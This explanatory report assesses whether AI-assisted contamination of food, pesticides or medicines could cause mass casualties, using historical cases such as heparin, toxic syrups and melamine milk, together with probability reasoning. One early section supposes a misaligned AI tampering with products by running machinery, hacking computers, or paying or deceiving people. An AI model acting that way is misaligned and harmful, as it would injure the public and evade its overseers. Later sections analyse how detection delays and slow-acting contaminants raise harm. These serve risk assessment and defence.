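# Could AI-assisted contamination of food, pesticides or medicines cause a catastrophe?

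## What is the scenario, and what would count as a catastrophe?

Food, pesticides and medicines pass through a supply chain of producers, processors, transporters and sellers before anyone uses them. Contamination is the presence of a harmful substance or organism in a product, whether by accident, fraud or malice. Governments passed laws against it long before computers existed. The newer worry is that a person using artificial intelligence (AI), or an AI system acting on its own, might contaminate a product that millions of people eat, spray on crops or take as medicine, and that the harm might spread widely before anyone traced its source.

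Researchers who debate catastrophic risks from AI mostly discuss engineered diseases, cyberattacks, war and the loss of human control over AI systems. They tend to mention contaminated products only in passing. Judging the contamination scenario requires a threat model, which is an account of who could cause the harm, by what steps, and what would stop them. The scenario has three versions with different culprits, so it needs three threat models.

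### Three versions of the scenario

The most familiar version is misuse, in which a person uses AI to cause harm intentionally. That person might be a lone poisoner, a member of a group or an agent of a state. AI might explain things, draw up plans or write software, but the person still has to do anything that requires manual work, money or physical access. The important factor is uplift, which is how much more a person can do with AI than without it. We learn little about AI from a poisoner who could have done just as well using a library, even if they asked a chatbot many questions.

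In another version, no human wants anyone hurt. A misaligned AI, one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, corrupts the product. It would need its own reason to do this and a way to act on physical goods, through machinery it already runs, computers it breaks into, or people it pays or deceives.

In the remaining version, nobody intends harm. A company lets an AI system run a plant or design a product. The system makes a mistake, or pursues a target such as output or cost too literally, and something harmful reaches customers. This is close to an ordinary industrial accident, and it is easier to catch than an attack because an attacker might study the inspectors and adapt to them. But if many plants ran the same software, they could all repeat the same mistake.

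The versions of this scenario overlap. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 kinds of AI risk over three anonymous rounds. They classed harm in which a human uses AI as a weapon as "weapons and cyberattacks", and harm that could equally come from misuse, misalignment or accident as "dangerous capabilities", but acknowledged that the two overlap in practice. Someone might, for instance, give an AI system a vague malicious goal and let it choose the means. The versions are still worth separating because different evidence bears on each. Tests of how much AI helps people, for example, provide a good deal of evidence about misuse but almost none about a factory fault.

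### Where the idea appears

Eleonore Pauwels, a researcher on emerging technology, described one version of this scenario in *From drone swarms to modified E. Coli*, published by the World Economic Forum in May 2019. The article drew on Pauwels's 2019 report for the UN University, *The new geopolitics of converging risks*. The scenario begins with hackers using machine learning to tamper with the data that guide automated biotech production, contaminating vital stocks of medicines. Later stages add a biological attack and a flood of false warnings on social media about contaminated antibiotics.

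Pauwels called this "a likely scenario" but gave no probability or casualty estimate, and did not discuss the tests done on medicines before they reach patients. Pauwels expected heavy economic costs and possibly deaths, and thought the worst damage would be to public trust in governments, laboratories, hospitals and the food supply. Pauwels did not describe contamination as a way to kill millions.

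On internet forums about AI risk, people have extended the idea to human extinction. The objections are more useful than the scenarios. In one exchange, a participant listed dozens of ways AI might kill everyone, including a product that secretly made its users infertile. Another replied that most people rarely take medicines, let alone the same medicine, and that others would notice infertility or a high death rate before the product reached a large share of humanity. This person thought tampering with food or water was more plausible, though still unlikely to succeed. A third view was that the AI would not have to reach everyone, since destroying civilisation's ability to react would be enough.

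A separate online thread discussed a widely used industrial chemical that causes sterility only after a long delay, so that everyone has absorbed it before anyone knows. One commenter replied that it would have to sterilise practically everyone it touched, because people who resisted it would go on having children. Another said that one can string together "what ifs" like this without end. These internet commenters offered no data, but they did identify the important factors, which are how many people one product reaches, how soon somebody notices, and whether the remaining society can respond.

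*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025), the most systematic catalogue of AI extinction stories, also leaves out infertility. It sorts events that kill all or nearly all humans by who intended the killing: nobody, a state, an institution, an individual or the AI itself. Critch and Tsimerman say they did not address infertility or falling birth rates because killing is more abrupt and therefore more urgent to prevent, and they apologise in case the omission is a mistake. It leaves a gap here, because forum writers turn to slow, hidden harm to fertility when they want contamination to affect everybody. None of the paper's stories features a poisoned product. The closest is the unintended case, in which a machine economy covers farmland with solar panels and lets pollution toxic to humans build up, until most of the remaining people starve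 or die of other side effects.

*Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a peer-reviewed review of possible causes of human extinction, mentions chemicals that researchers have linked to declining fertility. ÓhÉigeartaigh considers it premature to count them as extinction threats but says their effects deserve more research. The passage is about pollution and does not discuss AI.

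There is almost no research specifically on AI-assisted contamination. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on how to analyse catastrophic AI risks, gives four examples of such risks: disrupted infrastructure, compromised energy systems, new pathogens and military escalation. *Here's how AI could kill us all*, a September 2026 explainer for the general public from the news site Axios, covered weapons, attacks on infrastructure and loss of control, but not tainted food or medicine. An expert panel convened by Saeri and colleagues estimated a 21.5% chance of a catastrophic outcome from "dangerous capabilities" over five years if nobody adds new safeguards. But that category ranges from deception to weapons design, so the estimate can't be used to work out the risk from contamination alone.

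The closest established field is cyberbiosecurity, which deals with computer threats to biological data, laboratories and production. It is also small. In *Cyber-biological convergence*, Elgabry and Johnson (2024) searched for work published from 2017 to October 2022 on what engineered biology means for computer security. They found 52 studies that met their criteria, and AI misuse was one of the four threats they identified from those studies. Two papers from 2019 deal more directly with food and medicines. *Cyberbiosecurity*, on American food and farming, calls the field "nascent", and *Cyberbiosecurity for Biopharmaceutical Products* offers "an initial examination" of threats to biological medicines.

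Little has been written about this scenario, which is weak evidence for or against the risk. Specialists may have examined the idea and found it unpromising, or they may never have examined it. Any answer therefore has to draw on related subjects, such as the history of contamination, the regulation of food and drugs, and tests of what AI systems can do.

### Three scales of harm

Much of the disagreement comes from people using "catastrophe" for very different amounts of harm. In this report, a mass-casualty event kills or gravely injures thousands of people. A global catastrophe kills many millions or causes society to collapse across much of the world. Extinction kills everyone or leaves too few people for humanity to survive.

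Other writers use different thresholds. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that global catastrophe has no single precise definition. One proposal starts at 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of damage, and another at a tenth of the world's population, which today would be more than 800 million people. Saeri and colleagues set the threshold for "catastrophic" at 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses, so a contamination scare that killed nobody could qualify on cost alone. The AI laboratories also have their own thresholds. Axios points out that "doom" means extinction to some people and, to others, the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over it.

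A scenario can be credible at one of these scales but not at the next, because a bigger disaster needs different conditions, not just more poison. Contaminating one widely sold product may be enough to cause thousands of casualties, if the checks on it fail and some time passes before anyone identifies the cause. A chemical contaminant does not spread from person to person as an infection does, so to kill ten million people it would have to reach them through many products, makers and countries, and continue to do so after the first victims had raised the alarm. Otherwise, the contamination would have to set off some larger breakdown that caused most of the deaths.

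Extinction would require even more, according to ÓhÉigeartaigh. The catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone in every environment where humans live and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce, and human efforts to understand and respond to the threat would have to fail. This is "a very high bar" even for several disasters combined. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, reached a similar view of extinction by AI. They reported in Scientific American that each scenario they studied would be immensely hard to carry out and that none could happen by accident.

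The forum objection that few people take any one medicine is a strong argument against extinction but a weak one against a mass-casualty event, because a medicine taken by only one person in a thousand still has about eight million users worldwide. Ruling out extinction does not rule out thousands of deaths, and it is just as easy to make the reverse mistake of assuming that contamination that could kill thousands could also end humanity.

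### How to judge a claim that needs several steps

Any version of the scenario requires a series of steps that must all happen. Suppose there are five: someone capable decides to try, obtains what the plan requires, and gets it into a product; the product passes whatever checks it meets; and enough people use it before anyone recognises the cause. Suppose also that each step has a 30% chance. All the figures in this example are invented, only to illustrate the arithmetic.

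If each of the five steps has a 30% chance of success, and success at one doesn't change the chance of success at the others, the chance of completing all five is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 0.2%. But the steps may well not be independent, because a group with the skill and money to manage the first is more likely than most to manage the rest. If success at the first step raises the chance of success at each later one to 80%, the chance of completing all five is 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 12%, which is roughly fifty times higher.

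The original 30% figures can still be correct. A later step has a 30% chance overall if its chance is 80% when the first step succeeds and about 9% when it fails. The mistake was to keep using the 30% average after assuming that the first step had succeeded. The same problem arises in engineering and disaster research. *Multi-stage models for the failure of complex systems* (2018) gives the example of landslides, which become far more likely once a slope has lost its trees, perhaps to fire. Multiplying the average chance of a fire by the average chance of a landslide would badly understate the chance of both.

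Success at one step can also make later steps less likely. A contaminant that quickly makes many people ill, for example, may attract attention sooner. If success at the first step cut the probability of each later step to 10%, the probability of completing all five would be 0.003%. The same five averages of 30% can therefore produce overall probabilities that differ by a factor of about four thousand, so a list of percentages for each step is of very little use without an explanation of how the steps affect one another.

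AI could raise the odds of success at every step at once. In Critch and Tsimerman's story about murderous individuals, the plotters do this by rehearsing in a simulated world until they have worked out every point of failure. In practice, AI might help more with some steps than others. If it lifted two of the five steps to 80% and left the other three at 30%, the overall chance of success would be about 1.7%, which is seven times the original figure but far below 12%. The risk therefore depends heavily on which steps AI can help with, including whether it can help with the physical ones.

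Some writers distrust estimates made by multiplying the probabilities of many stages. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* describes how people, often innocently, list many stages, give each a moderate probability and multiply them to get a tiny result. Its example is the forecaster Nate Silver's case against Donald Trump winning the Republican nomination. Silver's reasoning implied that even if Trump passed the first four stages, he would have only a 25% chance of passing the last two, though passing four should have changed anyone's view of him as a candidate. The usual remedy is to estimate the probability of each step given that all the earlier ones have happened. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, does this for a long argument about AI takeover, but acknowledges the worry that even conditional estimates can be biased. Carlsmith also treats the result as a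 lower bound, because the catastrophe could happen without some of the argument's premises being true.

Alternative routes raise the total probability of catastrophe. One forum participant argued that an AI with many plans could accept a 50% chance of failure for each, since it can combine them. Another replied that the real chance of failure was much higher than 50%. The contamination scenario has three alternative versions, but if each had a 0.2% chance, their combined chance would be at most 0.6%. In this example, a mistake about how the steps depend on each other would distort the estimate far more than overlooking a route.

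The argument itself may also be wrong. *Probing the Improbable* (2008), a paper on risks with low probabilities and high stakes, argues that a calculated risk holds only if the reasoning behind it is sound. If there is a 10% chance that the five-step model behind the 0.2% figure above has missed something important, and the true risk in that case is 5%, the overall risk rises to about 0.7%, with most of it coming from the possibility of error. With so little research on this scenario, nobody should accept a very small estimate, or a large one, unless the reasons for it are strong.

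## How much harm has contamination done so far?

Several incidents of product contamination have each killed or seriously injured thousands of people. The best-documented were caused by accidents or by economic adulteration, which means adding or substituting a cheaper substance for profit without meaning to injure anyone. People who contaminated products to hurt others have done much less damage.

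The table lists the main cases. Time to detection is the time from the first exposure until someone recognised the product as the cause.

| Case | Cause | People exposed | People ill | Deaths | Time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated seed grain, Iraq, 1971–72 | Accident | Unknown, probably tens of thousands | 6,530 in hospital | 459 in hospital | About two months |
| Nitrosamines in blood-pressure medicines, found in 2018 | Accident | Millions | No confirmed cases; small estimated cancer risk | None confirmed | About six years |
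| Toxic oil, Spain, 1981 | Fraud | Unknown | About 20,000 | About 300 in the early stages | About six weeks |
| Melamine in milk, China, 2008 | Fraud | Millions of infants | About 294,000 | 6 | At least nine months |
| Toxic solvents in medicines, worldwide, since 1937 | Mostly fraud, some negligence | Unknown | Unknown | More than 1,300 reported | Weeks to months |
| Heparin, 2007–08 | Fraud, according to US investigators | Probably millions | Hundreds of reported reactions | Uncertain; 149 reports with matching symptoms | Up to 20 months |
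| Tylenol, Chicago, 1982 | Malice | Unknown | 7 | 7 | About a day |
| Salad bars, Oregon, 1984 | Malice | Unknown | 751 | 0 | Days to weeks |

The death counts are much more reliable than most of the exposure figures, which are rough guesses. Hospitals record deaths, but nobody counts the people who eat something contaminated and feel fine.

### Accidents

In the autumn of 1971, Iraq's government distributed imported seed grain that the suppliers had treated with a toxic fungicide. The grain was for sowing, but after a drought many farming families ground it into flour and baked bread. Few of them could read the English and Spanish warnings on the sacks, and people who ate the bread felt well for weeks. Hospitals eventually admitted 6,530 people, and 459 of them died. Some researchers have argued that the true toll was several times higher, because many villagers never reached a hospital.

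In 2018 regulators found nitrosamines, a family of chemicals that probably cause cancer, in valsartan, a blood-pressure drug that millions of people take every day. The impurity had formed by accident after a manufacturer changed its process about six years earlier. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) estimated that if 8,000 people took the highest dose of the affected drug daily for four years, it might cause one extra case of cancer among them over their lifetimes. A Danish study of about 5,000 users found no marked rise in cancer in the short term.

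The tablets reached far more people than the Iraqi grain but did much less harm. That is partly why they went undetected for far longer, since no doctor saw a sudden rise in an unusual illness. Other contaminants that stay hidden for years may also be weak.

### Fraud

In 1981 traders in Spain sold industrial oil as olive oil. About 20,000 people fell ill, about 300 died in the early stages, and many survivors had lasting damage. Doctors suspected an infection at first and took about six weeks to connect the illness with the oil. The authorities took the oil off the market without knowing which chemical in it was responsible. Scientists spent two decades trying to find out and never settled the question.

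The Chinese milk scandal made many more people ill but killed very few. Suppliers had added melamine, an industrial chemical, to diluted milk that went into infant formula. Parents began complaining to one large producer in late 2007, but no public warning came until September 2008. Scientific American's *Heparin Scare* reported an early count of thousands of sick infants and four deaths. By the end of November 2008, China's health ministry had counted six deaths and about 294,000 sick children, more than 50,000 of whom had needed hospital treatment.

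Toxic industrial solvents in medicines have killed a much larger share of their victims. Most of the recent cases involve cheap children's syrups in which the solvents replace safe but more expensive ingredients. *Contaminated Medicines and Integrity of the Pharmaceutical Excipients Supply Chain* (2025), a joint report by the UN Office on Drugs and Crime and the World Health Organization, counts at least 25 such cases over 90 years, with more than 1,300 reported deaths. *Protective factors against acute kidney injury in children*, a study published in May 2026, puts the death toll of the major outbreaks in the thousands and says that the death rate among affected children often exceeds 70%. Both totals may be reasonable, because the lower one includes only reported deaths, and a child's death from kidney failure far from a hospital may never be recorded.

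The series began with negligence in 1937, when an American company dissolved an early antibacterial drug in a toxic solvent without checking whether the solvent was safe, and 107 people died. In later cases, UNODC and WHO found both criminals who passed off industrial chemicals as pharmaceutical ingredients and manufacturers who broke quality rules, so "fraud" does not quite describe the whole series. None of those responsible seem to have intended to kill patients.

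These poisonings continue although doctors have understood the cause since 1937. At least 66 children died in The Gambia in 2022, and 268 more deaths were reported in similar cases in Indonesia and Uzbekistan. *Causes and risk factors for an acute kidney injury outbreak among children* found that Gambian children who had taken the suspect syrups had higher odds of kidney injury than children who had not. Laboratories in Ghana, France and Switzerland detected high levels of the solvents in samples. The Gambian children began falling ill in June, but the WHO did not issue its first alert until October. The early symptoms look like the ordinary childhood illness the medicine is meant to treat, so families may keep giving it.

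India had another outbreak in 2025. Moneylife's *WHO Flags Coldrif, Respifresh TR and ReLife Syrups, after Child Deaths* (2025) reported that the manufacturer made the main syrup in May. The South First's *WHO sounds alarm on toxic Indian cough syrups* reported that India's regulator notified the WHO on 8 October and that at least 23 children died. Detection therefore took no more than about five months, and probably much less, since a syrup takes time to reach the shops. Ensegundos.do's *Los jarabes para la tos que han matado 20 niños en la India* (2026) reported that India restricted the sale of cough syrup to authorised pharmacies in June 2026, after the arrest of a drug company's owner in connection with the deaths.

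The number of people a product makes ill is a poor guide to how many it will kill. Melamine in milk killed about one in 49,000 of the children it made ill, while the solvents in syrups have often killed most of the children they made ill. The milk reached millions of infants, and individual syrup outbreaks have reached far fewer. No case in the table both reached as many people as the milk and was as deadly as the syrups.

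### Heparin

Of these cases, the heparin case comes closest to the scenario of a hidden contaminant in a trusted medicine. Heparin prevents blood clots, and doctors give it before heart surgery and during dialysis, in which a machine cleans the blood of people whose kidneys have failed. Manufacturers make it from pig intestines, and at the time more than half of the world's supply originated in China.

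In early January 2008, Alexis Elward, a doctor at St. Louis Children's Hospital, alerted Missouri's health department to severe allergic reactions among children on dialysis. According to Scientific American, some of the children also had dangerously low blood pressure. The department passed the warning to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency.

GAO's *Food and Drug Administration* (2010), an audit by the US Congress's watchdog, describes what followed. Investigators first suspected a piece of medical equipment. On 9 January, two days after hearing of the reactions, the CDC told the FDA that the common factor might be heparin from Baxter, which supplied about half of the American market. Baxter recalled nine batches (quantities made and tested together) on 17 January. Reports of reactions kept coming, and in February the company wanted to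 recall nearly all its heparin. The FDA asked it to wait until the other large supplier could fill the gap, because a shortage would also endanger patients. Baxter went ahead with the wider recall on 29 February.

The standard tests of the time had missed the adulterant. The FDA brought in university scientists, and by early March they could tell contaminated heparin from clean. They identified the adulterant on 17 March, ten weeks after the first alarm. As with the Spanish oil, the recalls did not have to wait for the chemical analysis, because it was enough to know that the patients who reacted had received the same company's product.

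When companies checked samples they had kept, they found that adulterated raw heparin had entered the world's supply by May 2006, about 20 months before anyone noticed. It probably reached millions of American patients during 2007 and 2008, according to *Contaminated Heparin and Outcomes after Cardiac Surgery* (Kaiser, Ben Abdallah and colleagues, 2014).

Nobody knows how many patients the contaminated heparin killed. In April 2008 the FDA cited 81 deaths, a figure that appears in PBS News Hour's *FDA Links Heparin Deaths to Contaminated Chinese Supply* (2008) and many later accounts. FDA's *Information on Adverse Event Reports and Heparin* gives a fuller count, covering January 2007 to May 2008. It lists 246 reports of patients who died after receiving heparin from any manufacturer, 149 of which mention allergic symptoms or low blood pressure. Only three reports of deaths with those symptoms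 were made in 2006.

The monthly rate of such reports was therefore about 35 times higher than in 2006, but this comparison exaggerates the change. Of the 149 reports, 146 reached the FDA after the start of 2008, including some about deaths from early 2007. The agency explains that publicity about a side effect often prompts people to report more cases, sometimes months after the event. Many of the patients were also already very ill.

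The agency then looked more closely at 94 reports of deaths. According to GAO, it judged that only three had a probable or likely link to heparin. Even then, it could not tell whether the heparin was contaminated, because those reports did not give a batch number. Only 13 of the 94 reports gave one. So 81 is best read as the number of deaths that fitted the pattern at one point in the inquiry, and the true figure could be well below that.

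It could also be higher. Kaiser and colleagues compared 220 patients who had heart surgery at one St. Louis hospital while the contaminated heparin was in use with 918 similar patients from earlier and later years. Of the patients who may have received it, 20.9% had a serious complication such as a stroke, pneumonia or a heart attack, compared with 12.0% of the others. Deaths were also more common, at 5.9% compared with 3.5%, but in a group this small that difference could easily be chance. The hospital had not recorded which patient received which batch, and one hospital is weak evidence for a whole country. Still, if the difference in complications was real, the contamination harmed many people whose doctors blamed the operation and never filed a report.

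Contaminated heparin turned up in many countries. PBS News Hour reported that the FDA had traced it to 12 Chinese factories and 11 countries, and Pew Charitable Trusts' *Heparin* lists recalls in Australia, Japan and six European countries. Only the United States and Germany saw a rise in reactions. Chinese officials cited this as evidence that the adulterant was not to blame, and said that some of the heparin linked to reactions did not contain it. But countries also differed in the type of heparin they used, how doctors gave it and how they reported side effects, which weakens that comparison. CDC researchers avoided most of these problems by comparing 21 American dialysis centres that had seen reactions with 23 that had not, and they found a link between the reactions and the contaminated heparin.

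The motive was almost certainly money. Disease had reduced China's pig herds, and Pew Charitable Trusts reports that the price of heparin more than doubled between May and November 2007. The adulterant cost a small fraction as much as heparin, and one person in the industry estimated that whoever sold it made $1 million to $3 million. China denied that the contamination had happened there and refused the FDA's request to run a criminal investigation. At the time of Pew's report, nobody had identified or punished the culprits.

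The organisation that sets American standards for medicines rewrote its testing requirements for heparin in 2008, 2009 and 2014, and the first changes took effect after only three months, according to Szajek, Chess and colleagues (2016), in *The US regulatory and pharmacopeia response to the global heparin contamination crisis*. They credit the new tests with ending the surge in reactions. But reactions were back to their usual level by April 2008, according to GAO, so the recalls and the FDA's emergency screening of imports probably deserve much of the credit. The new tests have mattered more for keeping contaminated heparin out since then.

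### Malice

In September 1982 seven people in the Chicago area died after taking capsules of Tylenol, a common painkiller, that someone had poisoned. Three of the victims were from one family and had taken capsules from the same bottle, which helped officials link the deaths to Tylenol within about a day. The manufacturer recalled about 31 million bottles. No one has been convicted of the murders.

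Two years later, followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh contaminated salad bars in The Dalles, Oregon, with bacteria that cause food poisoning. The group was in a dispute with its neighbours and hoped to keep people from voting in a local election. The contamination made 751 people ill and sent 45 of them to hospital, but nobody died. Health officials soon traced the outbreak to the salad bars but blamed poor hygiene among restaurant staff. They only learned that it was deliberate about a year later, when the group fell apart and its leader accused former members.

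The Oregon attack was small compared with an accident involving related bacteria. In 1994, contaminated ice cream from a national brand made an estimated 224,000 Americans ill, about 300 times as many people as the attack did. Unlike the cult, the ice cream company had a way to deliver its product to customers all over the country.

Other poisoners have killed more people than the Tylenol murderer. In 2002 a restaurant owner near Nanjing, China, killed 42 people out of jealousy of a rival, and in 2015 a poisoned meal reportedly killed 45 Islamic State fighters. These are among the deadliest cases in a 2018 review of deliberate contamination of the food chain, which found that malicious contamination of food and water makes fewer than a hundred people ill in an average year and kills fewer than ten. By comparison, the WHO estimates that accidentally contaminated food makes 600 million people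 ill every year and kills 420,000.

### Why have deliberate attacks killed so few people?

On these figures, accidental contamination kills more than 40,000 times as many people as malicious contamination does, but we can infer little from this about what an attacker could achieve. Most of the 420,000 die of ordinary food poisoning, which can occur at any of the billions of meals eaten each day. Fraud is also common, because it is profitable. Comparing the harm done per attempt would be more useful, but nobody knows how many people have attempted mass poisoning.

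Some attacks may also have been mistaken for accidents, as the one in Oregon was for a year. The 2018 review mentions a suggestion that a food poisoning outbreak in Germany in 2011, which infected almost 4,000 people and killed 53, might have been deliberate. Investigators traced that outbreak to sprouts, and the evidence for an attack is weak. Even if it was an attack, fraud and accidents would still have done far more harm than attacks have. That would change only if an attack on the scale of the disasters in Iraq or Spain had gone unrecognized.

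There may be few recorded cases of mass harm from deliberate contamination because hardly anyone has tried to kill large numbers of people this way. Most deliberate poisoners in the 2018 review targeted particular people, often people they knew, and most of those cases had fewer than five casualties. Several of the political attacks had aims other than killing. The Oregon group wanted to lower voter turnout. The people who injected poison into Israeli oranges in 1978 said they wanted to damage Israel's economy, and they did, though the only victims were a few Dutch children who were briefly in hospital. States have also sometimes prepared for this kind of attack without carrying it out. During the Second World War, Britain produced infected cattle feed to drop on German farmland but never used it.

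Incompetence also explains some of the record. In 1992 Kurdish militants put poison in the water tanks of a Turkish airbase, but someone discovered it before anyone fell ill. In 2016 a man sprayed a poisonous mixture on food in several Michigan shops, but he seems to have made nobody sick.

The review mainly emphasises how difficult a large attack is. It argues that tampering with food just before people eat it is fairly easy but affects only those who happen to be there, while using the food system to reach a whole country requires inside knowledge, access, and a contaminant that survives processing and isn't caught by checks. Few attackers have had all of these. In the small number of cases involving radioactive material, every culprit already had access to it, usually through work in a laboratory, which suggests that access has been at least as scarce as knowledge.

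Difficulty cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the heparin sellers overcame it. They got an adulterant past the official tests and into patients in several countries for profit, with no political movement or state behind them as far as anyone knows. The sellers were already in the business, so the review's conclusion holds up better for outsiders than for insiders.

Mass poisoning is probably rare mainly because few people have tried it, which also limits what anyone can conclude about how difficult it is. Suppose that ten capable groups had seriously tried to kill thousands of people through food or medicine, each with the same chance of success, and that all ten had failed. That chance could have been as high as 26%, because even then all ten would fail about one time in twenty. A hundred failures would lower that upper limit to about 3%. There is no reliable list of serious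 attempts, but the known cases suggest that it would be short. The record is therefore much better evidence that mass poisoning is rare than that it is nearly impossible.

### How far can the past guide a forecast?

Almost all of this happened before capable AI systems were available, and how much that matters depends on which explanation is right. If few people want to poison strangers, AI will make little difference to the number who try, unless it makes the idea look more feasible to those already tempted. If the obstacle is incompetence, AI could make more difference, because it can supply advice. If the obstacle is access to the product, advice alone will not remove it. The record doesn't cleanly separate these explanations, so it can't show how much AI would change.

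History is also a weak guide to the worst outcomes. A disaster that killed ten million people would have more than 20,000 times the official death toll in Iraq, and nothing in the past 90 years has come close. But even if the chance of such a disaster were 3% every year, 90 years without one would not be very surprising. The true risk is very likely far smaller than that, but the lack of precedents isn't enough to show it. That would require showing what would stop a contaminant from reaching so many people.

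Past cases of fraud are a better guide than past malicious attacks to what a competent attacker could do with AI. The people who adulterated heparin already had much of what an AI system might offer someone else, such as technical knowledge and a plan that worked, and they also had business connections. Their product probably reached millions of patients in the United States alone and went unnoticed for as long as 20 months. This is a reasonable indication of how far a skilled and well-placed person could spread a contaminant through one medicine, but a much poorer indication of how many people they could kill. The sellers had good reason to want the drug to seem normal, and once patients reacted badly enough for doctors to notice, investigators identified a suspect product within days.

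## What limits the number of people harmed?

Some simple arithmetic helps explain why no past case combined the reach of the Chinese milk with the deadliness of the toxic syrups. The number of people a contaminated product seriously harms is roughly:

people harmed = new people exposed per day × share seriously harmed × days until the product is stopped

The number of people harmed cannot exceed the number who use the product, and it will be far lower unless the contaminant harms nearly everyone who takes it.

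Suppose a contaminated product reaches 50,000 new people a day and seriously harms 1 in 1,000 of them. These figures are invented. The product would harm 50 people a day, or 500 in 10 days and 5,000 in 100 days. Harming 5,000 people would be a mass-casualty event, but harming a million at the same rate would take about 55 years.

A more popular product would harm a million people sooner. If it reached 5 million new people a day and harmed 1 in 1,000 of them, it would take 200 days, but a billion people would still have to use it. At that rate, even a product that reached all of the roughly 8 billion people alive would harm only about 8 million. A contaminant would have to be much more dangerous to kill ten million people, and the more dangerous it is, the easier it is to notice.

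The word "new" in the formula matters because many people use the same product every day. A blood-pressure tablet reaches most of its regular users within a month or two, and after that only new patients add to the number exposed. Continued use can still raise the share who are harmed, as regulators feared with the nitrosamines in valsartan. By the FDA's estimate, ten million people taking the highest dose for four years would have had about 1,250 extra cases of cancer over their lifetimes.

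### Dilution, batches and market share

Large factories mix ingredients from many sources, so a contaminant in one ingredient can spread through more product. It then reaches more people, but each gets a smaller dose. The effect on the number of people harmed depends on how harm varies with dose. Many poisons do little below a certain dose, so beyond some point, further dilution reduces the number harmed. For example, if spreading the same amount of contaminant among ten times as many people cut the share harmed from 1 in 10 to 1 in 1,000, the number harmed would fall by 90%.

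For some contaminants, especially those that cause cancer, regulators often assume that risk is proportional to dose. On that assumption, if the same quantity were spread among ten times as many people, each would face a tenth of the risk, and the expected number harmed would stay the same. Wider distribution doesn't increase the harm from a fixed quantity in either case.

The harm is also limited because a contaminated batch runs out, even if nobody notices anything wrong. If each batch in the example served 200,000 people, one bad batch would be gone in four days and would harm about 200 of them. For the harm to continue for 100 days, 25 consecutive batches would have to be contaminated and pass the checks. If each had an independent 10% chance of being caught, the chance of all 25 passing would be about 7%. But the batches may not be independent. The standard tests for heparin repeatedly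 missed the adulterant, because a test that cannot detect a contaminant in one batch won't detect it in the next. Larger batches reach more people, but they also dilute the contaminant more, and one failed test takes more of the product off the market.

Market share determines how many people the product can reach. If the product harms 1 in 1,000 users, a brand with 5 million users could harm at most 5,000 of them, however long it stayed on sale. An ingredient that many brands share could harm more people. Contamination of a common ingredient can have more widespread effects over a longer time, according to guidance from FEMA, the US emergency management agency.

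Very occasionally, one product reaches most of a country's population. According to *Mesothelioma mortality in Europe*, about 90% of American children and 60% of adults received a polio vaccine between 1955 and 1963 that may have contained a monkey virus. Researchers later suspected the virus of causing mesothelioma, a cancer usually caused by asbestos, but *Malignant mesothelioma tumours* reports no conclusive evidence that infection from the vaccine did so. A contaminant can therefore reach an enormous number of people, but this one caused no obvious wave of illness.

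The UK Cabinet Office makes similar assumptions about what would make an accident serious. *Food supply contamination*, an entry in its national register of risks, describes a reasonable worst case in which food-poisoning bacteria or viruses contaminate a food that is widely eaten or is an ingredient in many products. Nobody identifies the source immediately, and tracing it is slow. Because the scenario is an accident, it doesn't give an upper limit for a deliberate attack.

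### The value of a few days

Several delays add up before a contaminated product is stopped. People take time to fall ill and see a doctor, the doctor may not order a test, and a laboratory has to confirm the result. Investigators must then find the product that the patients have in common. *Modeling the Public Health System Response to a Terrorist Event* (Hartnett, Paoli and Schaffner, 2009) simulates this process to estimate how many exposures the authorities could prevent by saving time. The simulation allows for differences between patients, between doctors and in how samples are processed, because an outbreak that would be caught quickly in one place may go unnoticed in another.

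In *Modeling the dynamics of contamination in the food supply*, a master's thesis at Purdue University, Bhatt estimated the effect of some of these delays by simulating part of the American food supply, from bulk suppliers to shoppers. Participants in an exercise decided when to trace, hold, test or recall products. A contaminated ingredient made 91,661 simulated people ill in the worst case, and the participants' decisions reduced this only to 77,500. Cutting the time per test from four days to one reduced the 77,500 to 36,759, a fall of 52.6%. Letting companies see four steps up and down the supply chain instead of one reduced the 77,500 by 29.5%.

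These exact percentages apply only to Bhatt's scenario, and Bhatt says the findings need checking against a more complex supply chain. But they show that a well-organised response can still come too late to help most people. In the simple formula, halving the time halves the harm. In practice, the gain can be larger or smaller because the number of people exposed changes from day to day.

A recall doesn't end exposure at once either, because people may have frozen food that they would normally eat within days, and may eat it weeks later without having heard about the recall. FEMA says a well-run response can still greatly limit casualties, and that news coverage of a large outbreak would help by spreading the warning.

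### Speed and concealment

A contaminant that harms people quickly is easier to notice and stop. One that acts slowly can reach more people first, but it also leaves more time to discover it, withdraw the product and treat those who have taken it. This tradeoff is the main obstacle to killing very large numbers of people through a product.

A delay before people fall ill can greatly increase the number harmed, whereas rarity postpones detection without increasing that number. Suppose that in the earlier example people fall ill two days after exposure, doctors identify the product once 20 people are ill, and removing it takes another ten days. The product is on sale for about 12 days and harms 620 people. If it harms only a tenth as many of those exposed, it stays on sale for 16 days because the 20 cases take longer to appear, but it harms only 80 people. If the harm is as common as in the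 first case but takes 200 days to appear, the product harms about 10,500 people.

Turchin's *Global Catastrophic Risks by Chemical Contamination* covers chemicals of every kind, including ordinary pollution. Turchin argues that most poisons have immediate, highly visible effects, so people can respond by shutting down the source or cleaning up. To threaten civilisation, a chemical would have to be hard to detect or impossible to stop. Turchin thinks a hard-to-detect chemical of this kind is more likely to arise by chance than by malice.

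Turchin lists slow but fatal harm as one condition for a global chemical catastrophe, but then calls this condition "self-contradicting". A poison that takes decades to kill lets many of its victims have children first, so it is poorly suited to ending humanity. The argument is weaker against smaller disasters, since a poison could still kill millions of people after they had children. Slow poisoning on that scale would also require the product to stay contaminated and popular throughout the delay, even as companies changed suppliers and recipes and customers changed brands. Some of those exposed would be safe if they stopped using it in time, although others might already have suffered irreversible damage.

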